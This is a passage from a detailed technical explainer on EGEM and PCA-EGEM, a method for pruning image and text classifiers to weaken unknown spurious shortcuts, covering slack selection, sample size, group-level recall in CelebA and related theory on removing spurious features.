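Suppose the network in the running example has learned that horses stand on grass, and that one neuron has an activation of 2 when there is grass and 0 otherwise. Half of the approved photographs show horses, all on grass, and the other half show cats indoors. The neuron's mean squared activation is 2 and its variance is 1. With *λ* = 0.1, EGEM keeps 95 percent of its signal, and PCA-EGEM would keep 91 percent even if no other neuron varied with it. A cat on a lawn would still get a higher horse score because of the grass.

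This shortcut is not strictly hidden, since the user's own images trigger it, and she may notice that the heatmaps highlight grass. But heatmaps do not reveal every shortcut of this kind. They did not reveal the blurred backgrounds in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, for example. If she approved the explanations without noticing the shortcut, her approval would protect it from pruning.

Researchers have found backgrounds hard to remove even when they know about them. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs combined with separate backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Without changing the networks, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the last-layer activations of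 three pretrained networks to tell the two kinds of bird apart. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

They first tried keeping only the neurons that responded most to the bird compared with the background. They scored each neuron with Integrated Gradients, using a mask that marked the bird in each training image. This helped two of the networks. For the third, DINOv2, it made almost no difference at best, probably because its individual neurons respond to both the bird and the background.

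They also tried keeping only the 20 widest principal directions, which resembles a very strong form of PCA-EGEM with a hard cutoff. Worst-group accuracy fell in all three networks:

| Features available to the classifier | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Neurons most focused on the bird (100, 350 and 700 kept) | 67.7% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| 20 widest principal directions | 51.3% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
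| Bird part found by a trained autoencoder | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| 20 widest principal directions of that part | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Estimated upper bound | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that the main principal directions usually contain spurious features. They did not test PCA-EGEM directly, because their sample was full of the misleading backgrounds and they trained a new classifier instead of preserving an old one. But their result shows that the assumption behind the method fails when the spurious feature is common, because the main directions then include the shortcut and selecting them makes things worse.

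Experiments with whitening on similar data support the same conclusion. Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which gives low-variance directions more influence, whereas PCA-EGEM gives them less. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) whitened the last-layer activations of networks before fitting a linear classifier, on data that included Waterbirds and the portraits of CelebA. The paper reports that whitening appears to help by making the classifier rely less on simple features, but also that simple features are not always spurious.

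The two approaches suit different samples. In Waterbirds, the background is simple and present in every image. In EGEM's setting, the tag is missing from the approved images, so the directions it uses have low variance. Low variance is a sign that the sample lacks a feature, whether or not that feature is legitimate.

### Can a better choice of directions separate the features?

The lower rows of the table show that Darbinyan and colleagues came close to the upper bound with an autoencoder that used a linear transformation to split the activations into a part for the bird, a part for the background and a remainder. So the two features were entangled, but a linear change of coordinates could largely separate them. To train the autoencoder, the researchers needed a label for the background of every image, and they repeated images with rare combinations of bird and background until all combinations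 were equally common. The user of a third-party model can't train one this way for a feature she has never seen, because she has no labels for it.

Linhardt and colleagues suggest replacing PCA with better ways of finding directions, such as searching for statistically independent components. They cite *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022), whose methods find directions that matter to the network's answer, whereas PCA finds directions along which the activations vary most.

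The simpler of the two methods, principal relevant component analysis, finds the directions that receive the most relevance on average. These are the leading eigenvectors of E[**ac**ᵀ + **ca**ᵀ], where **a** denotes the activations and **c** the network's response to small changes in them. Using these directions would fix one flaw of activity-based pruning, which also keeps active neurons that contribute nothing to the answer.

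Keeping the most relevant direction does not necessarily help against a tag. In the two-neuron example, if the horse score depends only on neuron 1, the most relevant direction leans toward that neuron and is about (0.92, 0.38). If a tag raises neuron 1 by 3, a filter that kept only this direction would let through 2.56 of that increase, compared with 1.46 for PCA-EGEM. It lets through more because it stays closer to the network's original strategy, which the tag exploits.

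The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, divides a layer into several groups of directions, or subspaces, each of which should capture a different part of the strategy. Chormai and colleagues applied it to the carton class in a pretrained VGG-16, using four subspaces. One subspace responded clearly to the Chinese watermark, and its relevance distinguished watermarked cartons from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.909, meaning a random watermarked image scored higher than a random clean one about 91 percent of the time. Spectral relevance analysis, which sorts whole heatmaps into groups, reached 0.842.

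The researchers then used this subspace to weaken the shortcut. They took images of cartons and of four classes that the network often confuses with cartons, and pasted watermarks onto a quarter of the non-carton images. Accuracy fell from about 82 to 76 percent. Subtracting the watermark subspace's contribution from the carton score recovered 3.6 points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked data recovered 4.8 points, but required making that data.

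Even this subspace contained some legitimate evidence about cartons, mostly evidence against the class, so the researchers subtracted only the part of its relevance above the average for carton training images. They could find the subspace only because their carton images included watermarks. They suggest, but leave to future work, protecting against unknown shortcuts by pruning directions that are irrelevant to the approved strategy.

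Removing a known artifact can also do harm if the artifact's direction is estimated imprecisely. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tested a method that estimates this direction from labeled examples and subtracts the activations along it. With the ordinary estimate, the corrected network did slightly better on images with the artifact, but its accuracy on clean images dropped significantly because the direction overlapped with other concepts. Making the directions of different concepts more nearly perpendicular reduced this damage.

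The two-neuron example shows why knowledge of the artifact matters. If a tag raises neuron 1 by 3, replacing the value of neuron 1 with the value of neuron 2 removes the tag and leaves every approved image unchanged, because the two neurons are always equal on those images. But if the tag raises neuron 2 instead, this filter copies it to neuron 1 and makes the network respond to it twice. The approved images are compatible with both tags, so the user cannot tell from them which filter to choose. PCA-EGEM treats the two neurons alike and lets about half of either tag through to each of them.

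## How strongly should one prune when the shortcut cannot be measured?

The user cannot tell from the approved images which directions a hidden feature uses, so her main decision is how strongly to prune. She can measure how much pruning lowers accuracy on her own images, but not how much of the shortcut is left.

### Why clean accuracy is a poor guide

Take the horse detector again, with its tag neuron of weight 3 and its neuron for horses seen from behind, which appear in one approved photograph in 400. Both neurons have a mean squared activation of 0.01, so EGEM prunes them equally. Suppose that a horse seen from behind gets a horse score of 2 from this neuron alone and a cat score of 0.5. After EGEM, the network gives these answers:

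| *λ* | Tagged cat | Horse seen from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.005 | Wrong | Right |
| 0.005 to 0.030 | Right | Right |
| Above 0.030 | Right | Wrong |

The user can find the upper limit if her validation images include a horse seen from behind, because her accuracy drops when *λ* passes 0.030. She can't find the lower limit from her data, because clean accuracy stays perfect down to zero and she has no reason to prune based on it. In a real network, even mild pruning tends to reduce accuracy slightly, so the weakest setting would usually have the best clean accuracy.

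Linhardt and colleagues therefore prune as strongly as the validation accuracy allows. In the example, this means a *λ* just under 0.030, which also corrects the tagged cat. This works because the shortcut here is easier to remove than the useful feature. If the tag neuron's weight were 30, *λ* would have to be about 0.15, and the network would no longer recognize horses seen from behind. The user could then correct the tagged cats only by misclassifying one more photograph in 400, a loss of 0.25 percentage points of accuracy. The slack is the loss of accuracy she is willing to accept to remove a shortcut.

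### How researchers choose when they know the feature

Most work on spurious correlations avoids this difficulty by using labeled examples of the feature. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many training methods, some of which need no such labels during training. Even for these methods, the researchers used the labels to choose the version of each network with the highest worst-group accuracy as the final one.

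Ordinary validation accuracy can be enough if the validation data contain the feature in realistic proportions. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tested its method on the Waterbirds photographs with and without background labels. Worst-group accuracy was 90.9 percent with the labels and 89.3 percent without them, when the researchers chose settings by average validation accuracy. They attribute the good result to validation data that resemble the test data. This condition fails when the feature is hidden. Even when the feature is present, Delzer and Bender found that validation sets often contain too few of the decisive examples for reliable tuning.

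Domain generalization, the study of networks that must work in environments unlike their training data, has a similar problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that an algorithm is incomplete without a strategy for choosing its settings. For incomplete algorithms, they allow "oracle" selection, in which researchers choose the settings using the test environment. This can make a method look much better than it is. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's observation that most of the reported gains on Colored MNIST, a standard test with colored digits, vanish without access to the test environment.

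EGEM meets their requirement, since a user can follow its selection procedure with clean data alone.

### One number for all layers

A network with many refined layers has many values of *λ* to set. Linhardt and colleagues reduce them to a single number, *α*, between 0 and 1. They number the refined layers from 1 to *L* in order of depth and give layer *l* the target

$$\tau_l=1-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{l-1}{L-1}$$

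The target is an upper limit on the average pruning coefficient in that layer. With five layers and *α* = 0.2, the targets are:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the average coefficient | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first layer's target is always 1, which any *λ* satisfies, and the last layer's target is *α*. Lowering *α* therefore strengthens pruning in every layer except the first.

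The average coefficient falls steadily as *λ* rises, so a simple search can then find the *λ* that meets each target. Suppose a layer has three neurons with mean squared activations of 4, 4 and 0.01, and the target is 0.6. At *λ* = 0.1 the average coefficient is 0.68. Doubling *λ* repeatedly gives 0.65, 0.61 and then 0.56, so the right *λ* lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Narrowing this interval gives *λ* ≈ 0.5.

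For EGEM and PCA-EGEM, the researchers held back 20 percent of the user's data for validation and pruned the network with 14 values of *α* from 0.00001 to 1. They kept the smallest *α* for which validation accuracy fell by no more than the slack. With a slack of zero, the pruned network must do at least as well on the validation data as the original.

On the image benchmarks, the approved examples include only images that the original network classifies correctly. If the validation images come from these examples, the original network's accuracy on them is 100 percent. The slack is then the share of these images that the pruned network is allowed to misclassify.

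The chosen *α* can be very small. In the portrait experiment, a slack of 5 percent led to *α* = 0.01. In a layer of 512 neurons, an average coefficient of 0.01 is roughly equivalent to keeping five directions whole and removing the rest. The network could still do its task because a few high-variance directions carried most of the information it needed.

### When α has little effect

A target for the average coefficient behaves differently from a fixed *λ* because directions without variance have a coefficient of zero but still count toward the average. In VGG-16's layers of 4,096 neurons, 1,400 approved images give at most 1,399 directions with variance, so the average PCA-EGEM coefficient cannot exceed 0.34, however small *λ* is. Any target above 0.34 is already met, so the search does not raise *λ*.

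As a result, even at *α* = 1, PCA-EGEM by its formulas still removes every direction that is missing from the approved data, including in the first refined layer. With 50 images in total, at most 49 of the 4,096 directions survive, so the user has no mild setting. If even *α* = 1 lowers accuracy by more than the slack allows, she can only collect more images, leave that layer unrefined or keep the original network.

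### What different amounts of slack did

Linhardt and colleagues repeated their image experiments with different amounts of slack, presenting the results as curves with few exact numbers. On most datasets, as slack increases, the gap between clean and poisoned accuracy first shrinks to a minimum, or stays there if it starts there, while pruning removes unused or spurious features. Beyond a certain slack, both accuracies fall because the network loses features it needs for correct answers.

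On the digits, PCA-EGEM with 5 percent slack reduced accuracy by about 4 percent on both clean and poisoned images. With 0 percent slack, it would have removed the shortcut without any loss. The selection procedure always takes the strongest pruning within the limit, so a user tends to lose accuracy up to that limit whether or not removing the shortcut requires it. The loss may be smaller than the limit because the 14 values of *α* are widely spaced. On the film reviews, PCA-EGEM reduced accuracy by 2.3 points with 5 percent slack.

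Five percent was also too much for the carton–envelope task. The three carton tasks share a watermark but did best at different pruning strengths, so knowing what the artifact looks like would not have been enough to choose the slack.

PCA-EGEM gave the most robust networks over a wide range of slack values. Its advantage over the other methods was larger below 5 percent slack than at the 5 percent used for the main results.

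### Where the advice of 1 to 5 percent comes from

The paper recommends a slack of 1 to 5 percent as a rule of thumb, possibly lower for smaller samples. The researchers derived this range from the same experiments, in which they could see the poisoned accuracy. Users will not have that information, so the recommendation involves a small amount of oracle selection.

The effect on the reported results is probably modest. The researchers used one slack for every task and method, instead of the best slack for each. On the digits and the envelopes, this choice made their method look worse. The film review experiment, which is not in an earlier version of the paper, is the closest thing to an independent test. Pruning worked well there at 5 percent slack, but the experiment covers only one artifact.

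The range is harder to defend as advice for new problems. The benchmarks cover four artifacts and networks that can lose a few points of accuracy without much consequence, so they do not show that a shortcut in another network will disappear before clean accuracy has dropped by 5 percent. In the horse example with a tag weight of 30, the accuracy lost by removing the shortcut depended on how many photographs showed horses from behind, which is unrelated to the tag.

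### How many approved examples are enough

To test the effect of sample size, Linhardt and colleagues pruned with 25, 50, 200, 500 and 700 approved images per class, again with 5 percent slack and five runs each. In most cases, small samples were very effective at raising accuracy on poisoned data. A small sample leaves many neurons and directions inactive, and pruning removes them, including those a spurious feature would use.

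A small sample does not cover all the features that the network needs for new images, so pruning also removes some of them and lowers clean accuracy. A larger sample was usually better, especially for clean accuracy. Clean accuracy often leveled off with fewer images at 1 percent slack than at 5 percent.

The slack should limit this loss, but a small validation set can hardly detect it. For a task with two classes, holding back 20 percent of the images gives:

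| Approved images per class | Validation images | Errors allowed at 5% slack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 1 |
| 200 | 80 | 4 |
| 500 | 200 | 10 |
| 700 | 280 | 14 |

Suppose pruning has damaged the network so badly that it misclassifies one image in ten. With 10 validation images, it would have a 35 percent chance of making no errors and passing the test. With 280 images, its chance of staying within 14 errors would be below 1 percent.

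The researchers repeated images to fill up small classes, which can make the test even easier to pass. If copies of the same photograph ended up in both the pruning and validation data, the validation accuracy would overestimate accuracy on new photographs. The paper does not say whether they kept such copies apart.

### Why more data sometimes lowered accuracy

Contrary to the usual pattern, clean and poisoned accuracy both fell as the sample grew on the digits and the carton–envelope task, and the gap between them stayed almost constant. Linhardt and colleagues infer that the networks lost useful features and did not become more dependent on the shortcut. They also note that these are the two tasks for which 5 percent slack prunes too strongly.

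Their explanation is that more images activate more neurons, so fewer coefficients are zero and pruning may become weaker. This is correct for a fixed *λ*, but it does not fit the results well, because weaker pruning should have raised accuracy if pruning was already too strong on these tasks.

The layer targets are another possible explanation. Take a layer with 100 directions and a target of 0.2. Suppose a small sample has a variance of 1 along 20 directions and none along the rest. A *λ* close to zero then gives an average coefficient of about 0.2, and the 20 directions keep almost all of their signal. If a larger sample has a variance of 1 along 40 directions, meeting the same target requires *λ* = 1, which lowers the coefficient of each of the 40 to 0.5. At the same *α*, useful directions are therefore pruned more with the larger sample.

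The validation set could add to this effect. With 25 images per class, the carton–envelope network may make no errors on its 10 validation images, in which case the nominal 5 percent slack allows no errors. With 700 per class, the procedure can use the full 5 percent. Repeating the experiment with a fixed *α* or a separate validation set of constant size would show which explanation is right.

Users with few images could therefore lower the slack without losing much, as the paper suggests, but they should not rely on the validation set for protection. They could reserve more of their images for validation, but that would leave fewer for computing the coefficients.

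### Why slack means something else for Retrain

For Retrain, the strongest setting is the largest number of passes through the approved data, up to 100. Training on clean images usually maintains or improves accuracy on similar images, so the 5 percent slack may hardly restrict retraining, though it can limit pruning tightly.

Adding clean images also does not help Retrain remove a shortcut. A neuron that detects the tag is silent on clean images, so training leaves its weights unchanged whether there are 25 images or 700. Retrain does learn from additional images, so it may be the better choice for a user who has a large sample and mainly wants higher clean accuracy.

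### Which layers to prune

The layer schedule comes from work on making networks smaller. In *Fast On-the-fly Retraining-free Sparsification of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ashouri and colleagues (2018) proposed a "triangular method" that deletes few weights in the first layers and progressively more toward the end. They chose this schedule because early convolutional layers have fewer weights than later ones, and because deleting too much there cuts off many paths through the rest of the network. They also described a flat method with the same threshold for every layer.

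These are good reasons for protecting accuracy, but they don't indicate where a shortcut acts, and the skin patches were easiest to detect in the early layers. Linhardt and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the type of artifact could guide the choice of layers. Because their user doesn't know the type, they refine layers throughout the network. They do not report a comparison between schedules.

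A user who suspects simple visual artifacts, such as colored marks or borders, could try a flatter schedule. She could measure the loss in clean accuracy on her validation set, but she could not measure the benefit. Choosing among many schedules by clean accuracy would bring back the original problem, because it would tend to select the schedule that prunes least.

### What the user can check before deployment

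Some of the quantities that matter are available from the approved data, while others remain assumptions:

| Quantity | Can the user check it? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on images like her own | Yes, as precisely as her validation set allows |
| Average coefficient in each layer, and the share of directions with no variance | Yes, from the recorded activations |
| Response to an artifact she can think of | Yes, by pasting it onto her images |
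| Absence of the spurious feature from her approved images | Only as far as she can recognize it |
| Overlap between the hidden feature and approved content | No |
| Poisoned accuracy | No |
| Share of future inputs with the feature | No |

BIFOLD's description of the method centers on the assumption that the feature is absent. Careful inspection of the heatmaps makes this assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

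As a partial test, the user could add colored marks, lettering and frames to 100 of her photographs and count how many of the network's answers change as a result, both before and after pruning. If fewer answers change after pruning, the network has become less sensitive to those artifacts, but a hidden shortcut might depend on something she did not try.

Once the network is in use, she can learn more by monitoring how the original and pruned networks differ on new data, as Linhardt and colleagues suggest. If the two disagree far more often on new images than on her validation images, the new images probably contain something that her sample lacked. The disagreement alone does not show which network is right, so she would have to look at those images herself, and they could be the first ones in which she sees the tag.

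## What does the pruning sacrifice?

When the original and pruned networks disagree about a new image, the pruned one may be wrong. Pruning can lower accuracy on images like the user's own, as it did with the film reviews. It can also weaken valid features that her approved examples lack, or remove a weak cue from images that contain no better evidence. Her validation images measure the loss of ordinary accuracy, but they are a poor test of whether pruning has damaged rare features or weak cues.

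### Unseen valid features

EGEM cannot distinguish a spurious feature from a valid one when neither appears in the approved images, so it prunes the neuron for copyright tags and the neuron for horses seen from behind equally. Suppose two users' networks produce the same activations on all their approved images, but a neuron that barely activates on those images detects copyright tags in one network and saddles in the other. Both users compute the same coefficient for that neuron, although only the tag detector should be deleted.

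Heatmaps cannot show what the pruning sacrifices, because an inactive neuron gets no relevance. Any method that works only from approved examples has to make an assumption about everything else, and EGEM treats whatever the examples lack as suspect. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a mostly theoretical study of removing shortcuts by editing training images, cites a general result that two causal models can produce the same training data and still differ in which feature remains reliable when conditions change.

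The user can draw on knowledge that isn't in the activations to protect features from pruning, but only features she thinks of. If she realizes that only one of her 400 photographs shows a horse from behind, she can add 20 more. The mean squared activation of the neuron for such horses then rises from 0.01 to 0.2, and at *λ* = 0.1 its coefficient rises from 0.09 to 0.67.

A feature that appears in one in 400 images of a class has a 61 percent chance of being absent from 200 approved images of that class, and a 17 percent chance of being absent from 700. Losing one such feature hardly affects accuracy, but if the network relies on fifty of them, each in different images, one image in eight depends on one of them.

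BIFOLD's plans for future work include more precise removal that avoids "collateral damage" to useful neurons. Better directions could help where a useful feature shares neurons with a shortcut, but they would not help with a valid feature that the sample lacks.

### Blond hair and shirt collars

The portrait experiment by Linhardt and colleagues shows both gains and losses from pruning a single network. They trained the network to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. It reached a test accuracy of 93 percent. They then imagined a user who wants to find the blond people in a set of images without missing particular groups.

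A network can be 93 percent accurate overall and still do badly on such groups. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) reports that blond women make up 14 percent of CelebA's training images and blond men 0.85 percent. A network that called nobody blond would be right about 85 percent of the time, and one that missed every blond man would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

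Bender and colleagues explain that a person's sex is a spurious cue for hair color because few men in the training images are blond. Neckties, goatees and sideburns are correlated with being male, so a network can improve its training accuracy by lowering the "blond" score whenever it detects one of them.

Linhardt and colleagues pruned the network with PCA-EGEM, using 200 approved portraits per class, and then examined it on test images, as a user could after deploying it. In the original network's heatmaps, hair counted in favor of "blond" and shirt and suit collars counted heavily against it. After pruning, hair was still relevant, but collars counted against "blond" much less. The published heatmaps come from images on which the detection of blond hair changed strongly, so they don't show how common the change is.

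The researchers also measured recall, the share of blond people whom the network finds. For each attribute, they sampled up to 5,000 test images of people with that attribute and compared recall before and after pruning. They show the results in a bar chart and give no exact figures in the text. Recall rose substantially in groups where it had been low, such as men and people with neckties or goatees. It fell very little in most groups where it had been high.

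Recall over the whole test set barely changed, as one would expect even with a large gain among men. Only about 6 percent of the blond people in CelebA's training images are men, so if the same holds for the test images, a rise of 30 percentage points in their recall would add less than 2 points overall. The result for men is also less certain because so few of them are blond. The error rates that Hooker and colleagues report imply that about 2.3 percent of the men in the test set are blond, so a sample of 5,000 men would contain around 116 blond men.

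To check the role of the collars, Linhardt and colleagues covered the bottom of each portrait with a picture of a wall and repeated the analysis without pruning. Recall improved for people with neckties, sideburns or goatees, and for men, so something in the lower part of the image had been suppressing the answer "blond". The wall also hides neckties and other clothing, so the test does not isolate collars as the cause.

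The collars were probably not hidden from the user. The hair mask accepts portraits in which a collar has a small share of the relevance, and some of the 200 portraits of people without blond hair probably showed collars. The pruning kept only a few directions, so it may have weakened the response to collars simply because they were a minor source of variation.

### Hats and blurred portraits

Recall fell substantially for people wearing hats and for blurred images, where the hair is hard to see. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the original network made up for this by using weakly correlated cues, such as lipstick or heavy makeup. Hats and blur are rare, so the approved sample probably contained few examples of this strategy, and pruning removed it. Images of blond people in these groups that had barely reached the threshold then fell below it.

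The hair mask makes such examples even rarer, because it also rejects portraits in which makeup carries much of the relevance. The approval step therefore excludes the images on which the network relied most on the weak cue. It also excludes every blond person the original network missed, because approved images must have correct predictions.

However, the explanation does not follow directly from the pruning rule. Lipstick and makeup are common among celebrities, so the neurons that respond to them were probably active on many approved portraits, and the rule would tend to keep them. These cues may vary too little to survive such strong pruning, or blur and hats may shift the activations in directions that the approved portraits do not cover. Comparing recall for people in hats with and without lipstick would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper does not report this.

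Whatever the mechanism, a small change in a score is enough to cause the loss. Suppose the network answers "blond" when the score is at least 1, and that pruning halves the contribution of lipstick, which is 0.5:

| Portrait | Hair | Lipstick before | Score before | Lipstick after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Blurred | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

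Both scores fall by 0.25, but only the blurred portrait gets a different answer. The small score changes that Linhardt and colleagues measured on clean benchmark images are therefore reassuring only for typical images, whose scores are far from the threshold. Changes that small could still alter the answers for groups whose scores are close to it.

The validation set would hardly reveal such losses. If the researchers held back 20 percent of the portraits, as in their benchmarks, they had 40 per class, and a group that made up 2 percent of them would contribute one image or none. Delzer and Bender included this kind of scarcity in their comparison of correction methods because earlier evaluations had often used validation data with many examples from rare groups and so overestimated how robust the methods are in practice.

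### Precision against recall

Precision is the share of people classified as blond who really are blond. In the portrait experiment, it rose for hats and blurred images, where recall fell, and often fell where recall rose.

Linhardt and colleagues attribute both the rise for hats and blur and the loss of recall to the removal of weak cues. Without those cues, the few people whose hair is clearly visible stand out, so the people the network still calls blond are more likely to be blond.

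For men, the opposite change could matter a lot to a user who wants to find blond people. The networks that Hooker and colleagues trained on the same task missed 62.65 percent of blond men and wrongly called 0.93 percent of the other men blond. Among 10,000 men, about 233 of them blond, such a network finds 87 blond men and returns 91 others, a precision of 49 percent. If a correction raised recall to 60 percent and the false positive rate to 2 percent, the network would find 140 blond men but return 195 others, and precision would drop to 42 percent. When blond people are rare, a small increase in the false positive rate can lower precision despite a large gain in recall.

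This trade may suit someone assembling a varied set of portraits, but not someone who has to check every result by hand. A user can raise recall in any group, at the expense of precision, by lowering the score at which the network answers "blond". The paper doesn't give a measure that separates such a threshold shift from a better network. If the pruned network found more blond men than the original at the same precision, it would have become better at recognizing them. Recall over the whole test set stayed nearly constant, which is evidence against a uniform shift across all groups, but not against separate shifts in different groups.

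### Ordinary pruning on the same task

Pruning does not balance the groups by itself. Hooker and colleagues studied the usual kind, which deletes the smallest weights to save memory and computing time. They trained ResNet-18 networks to detect blond hair in CelebA, removed up to 99 percent of the weights during training, and trained 30 networks at each level. Removing 95 percent lowered average accuracy only from 94.73 to 93.39 percent. The group error rates, calculated here from the baseline values and relative changes they report, were:

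| | Original | 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Other men called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Other women called blond | 4.12% | 4.38% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize that false positives grew by half among men, compared with 6 percent among women. They conclude that compression sacrifices rare attributes to preserve overall performance. In percentage points, though, the largest loss in the table is in recall for blond women, so the damage was not confined to the rarest group.

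PCA-EGEM raised the recall of blond men, while this kind of pruning lowered it. The methods remove different things and the networks differ too, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. But a small drop in average accuracy can accompany much larger changes in particular groups.

Hooker and colleagues also identified the test images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. They found 555 such images after removing 30 percent of the weights and 5,057 after removing 95 percent. Images with rare attributes were overrepresented among them. Someone who has pruned a network with EGEM could likewise look at where its answers differ from the original network's to find the affected groups, without having labels for those groups.

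### When removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy

Removing a feature unrelated to the task can hurt accuracy even when the valid features already determine the answer. Khani and Liang (2020) show this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* by comparing a model that uses a spurious feature with one fitted to the same data without it.

The theory covers linear regression under strict conditions. The valid features **z** determine the target *y* exactly, and the spurious feature *s* is a fixed combination of the valid features, so it adds no information. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

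In one of their examples, *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and *s* = *z*₁ + *αz*₂, where *α* is a fixed number. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1, *z*₂ = 0, *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Without *s*, the model gives *z*₁ a weight of 2 and *z*₂ a weight of 0. With *s*, it can fit the example with a weight of 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s*, which has a smaller sum of squares, 2 instead of 4. Its prediction is then

$$z_1+s=2z_1+\alpha z_2$$

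The training data contain no information about *z*₂, whose true weight is 2. The model's weight on *z*₂ is *α* with *s* and 0 without it. Removing *s* therefore raises the error if *α* is between 0 and 4, and lowers it if *α* is outside that range.

In general, the effect of removing the spurious feature depends on whether it has the same relationship to the target in directions the training data cover as in directions they don't. Groups of test examples vary along different uncovered directions, so removal can help one group and hurt another. Khani and Liang also prove that removal is not guaranteed to help even when the spurious feature is independent of the target in the data. Removal always does better on one measure, the error when *s* takes its worst possible value for each example.

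They found similar patterns in small neural networks. In one experiment, they trained networks with 1,000 labeled CelebA portraits to predict whether a person wears lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature, and averaged 50 runs:

| Group | Share of test images | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
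| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earring cue helped people for whom it pointed to the wrong answer and hurt those for whom it pointed to the right one. This part of the result also applies to EGEM. If cartons keep arriving with watermarks, a network that ignores them loses a useful cue.

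The theorem applies less directly. Khani and Liang fit a new model without the feature, whereas EGEM keeps the existing weights and scales activations. Their spurious feature is also present in the training data and known to whoever removes it. They exclude two causes of lower accuracy that earlier research had identified: valid features that are too noisy or too weak, and removal that damages the valid features. Portraits with hats or blur fit the first cause, and the entangled features discussed earlier fit the second, so EGEM's known losses come from causes that the theorem excludes. The theorem would be more relevant to a user who prunes her network and then retrains it on a small sample. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the loss in accuracy shrank as Khani and Liang added training data.

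### Can pruning create a new shortcut?

A classifier's answer depends on the balance between signals, so weakening one signal, even with EGEM, gives the others more influence. Linhardt and colleagues overlook this when they infer that their methods cannot create new shortcuts because the methods only reduce a network's sensitivity (with an exception for single neurons under PCA-EGEM).

Khani and Liang describe a model that fits a single training example by giving a weight of 2/3 to each of two spurious features, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and to one valid feature. When they remove *s*₂ and refit the model, the weights of *s*₁ and the valid feature rise to 1, whereas pruning would leave both at 2/3. Either way, the share of *s*₁ in the output for the training example rises from a third to a half. Multiplying every score by the same factor does not change which class scores highest, so keeping the weight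 of *s*₁ at 2/3 would not help a classifier.

In the lipstick experiment, Khani and Liang removed hair color from a model that used both hair color and earrings, and accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell modestly, from 37.0 to 33.3 percent.

Alavi works out when such a loss occurs in a linear classifier. Suppose that a valid feature contributes 2 to the score for the correct class, a tag contributes 3 if it points to that class and −3 if it points to the other, and the background contributes 2.5 or −2.5 in the same way. The answer is correct if the total is positive:

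| Tag points to | Background points to | Score with the tag's signal | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | Correct class | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Correct class | Wrong class | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong class | Correct class | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong class | Wrong class | −3.5 | −0.5 |

Removing the tag's signal raises the lowest score from −3.5 to −0.5. But the images in the second row now get a wrong answer, because the tag had been hiding the network's dependence on the background. Two of the four groups now fail instead of one, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never reduces the lowest score, but a group goes from right to wrong exactly when its score was positive and no larger than the signal it lost.

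Alavi removes shortcuts by training on images edited to randomize them, rather than by pruning. But in one of the two settings the theory covers, the weights of the remaining features do not change, just as in a pruned network. In simulations, the theory correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall in 99.4 percent of 19,200 combinations of removed shortcuts and groups. When only half of the training images were edited, the shortcuts kept some weight and only 35 percent of the predicted losses occurred. Soft pruning also leaves part of a signal in place, so it may cause fewer such losses than complete removal, though it corrects less.

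EGEM is particularly likely to produce this imbalance because it protects any shortcut that is active in the approved images and weakens those that are not. In the skin lesion benchmark, it would weaken the response to patches but keep any reliance on rulers as a sign of melanoma. If an ordinary mole were photographed with both a patch and a ruler, the original network might classify it correctly because the patch outweighs the ruler. The pruned network, which responds less to the patch, might call the mole a melanoma.

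The benchmarks could not detect this, because Linhardt and colleagues tested each network with only one kind of artifact. A direct test would be to train a network on images with two artifacts, leave one of them in the approved sample, and measure accuracy before and after pruning for all four combinations.

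## How does it compare with other protections against unknown shortcuts?

A shortcut may be unknown because the user has not noticed the cue in her images, or because none of her images contain it. EGEM is meant for the second case. Most other methods work only in the first, and they differ in how much the user must learn about the cue before they can help.

### Methods that need labeled examples of the cue

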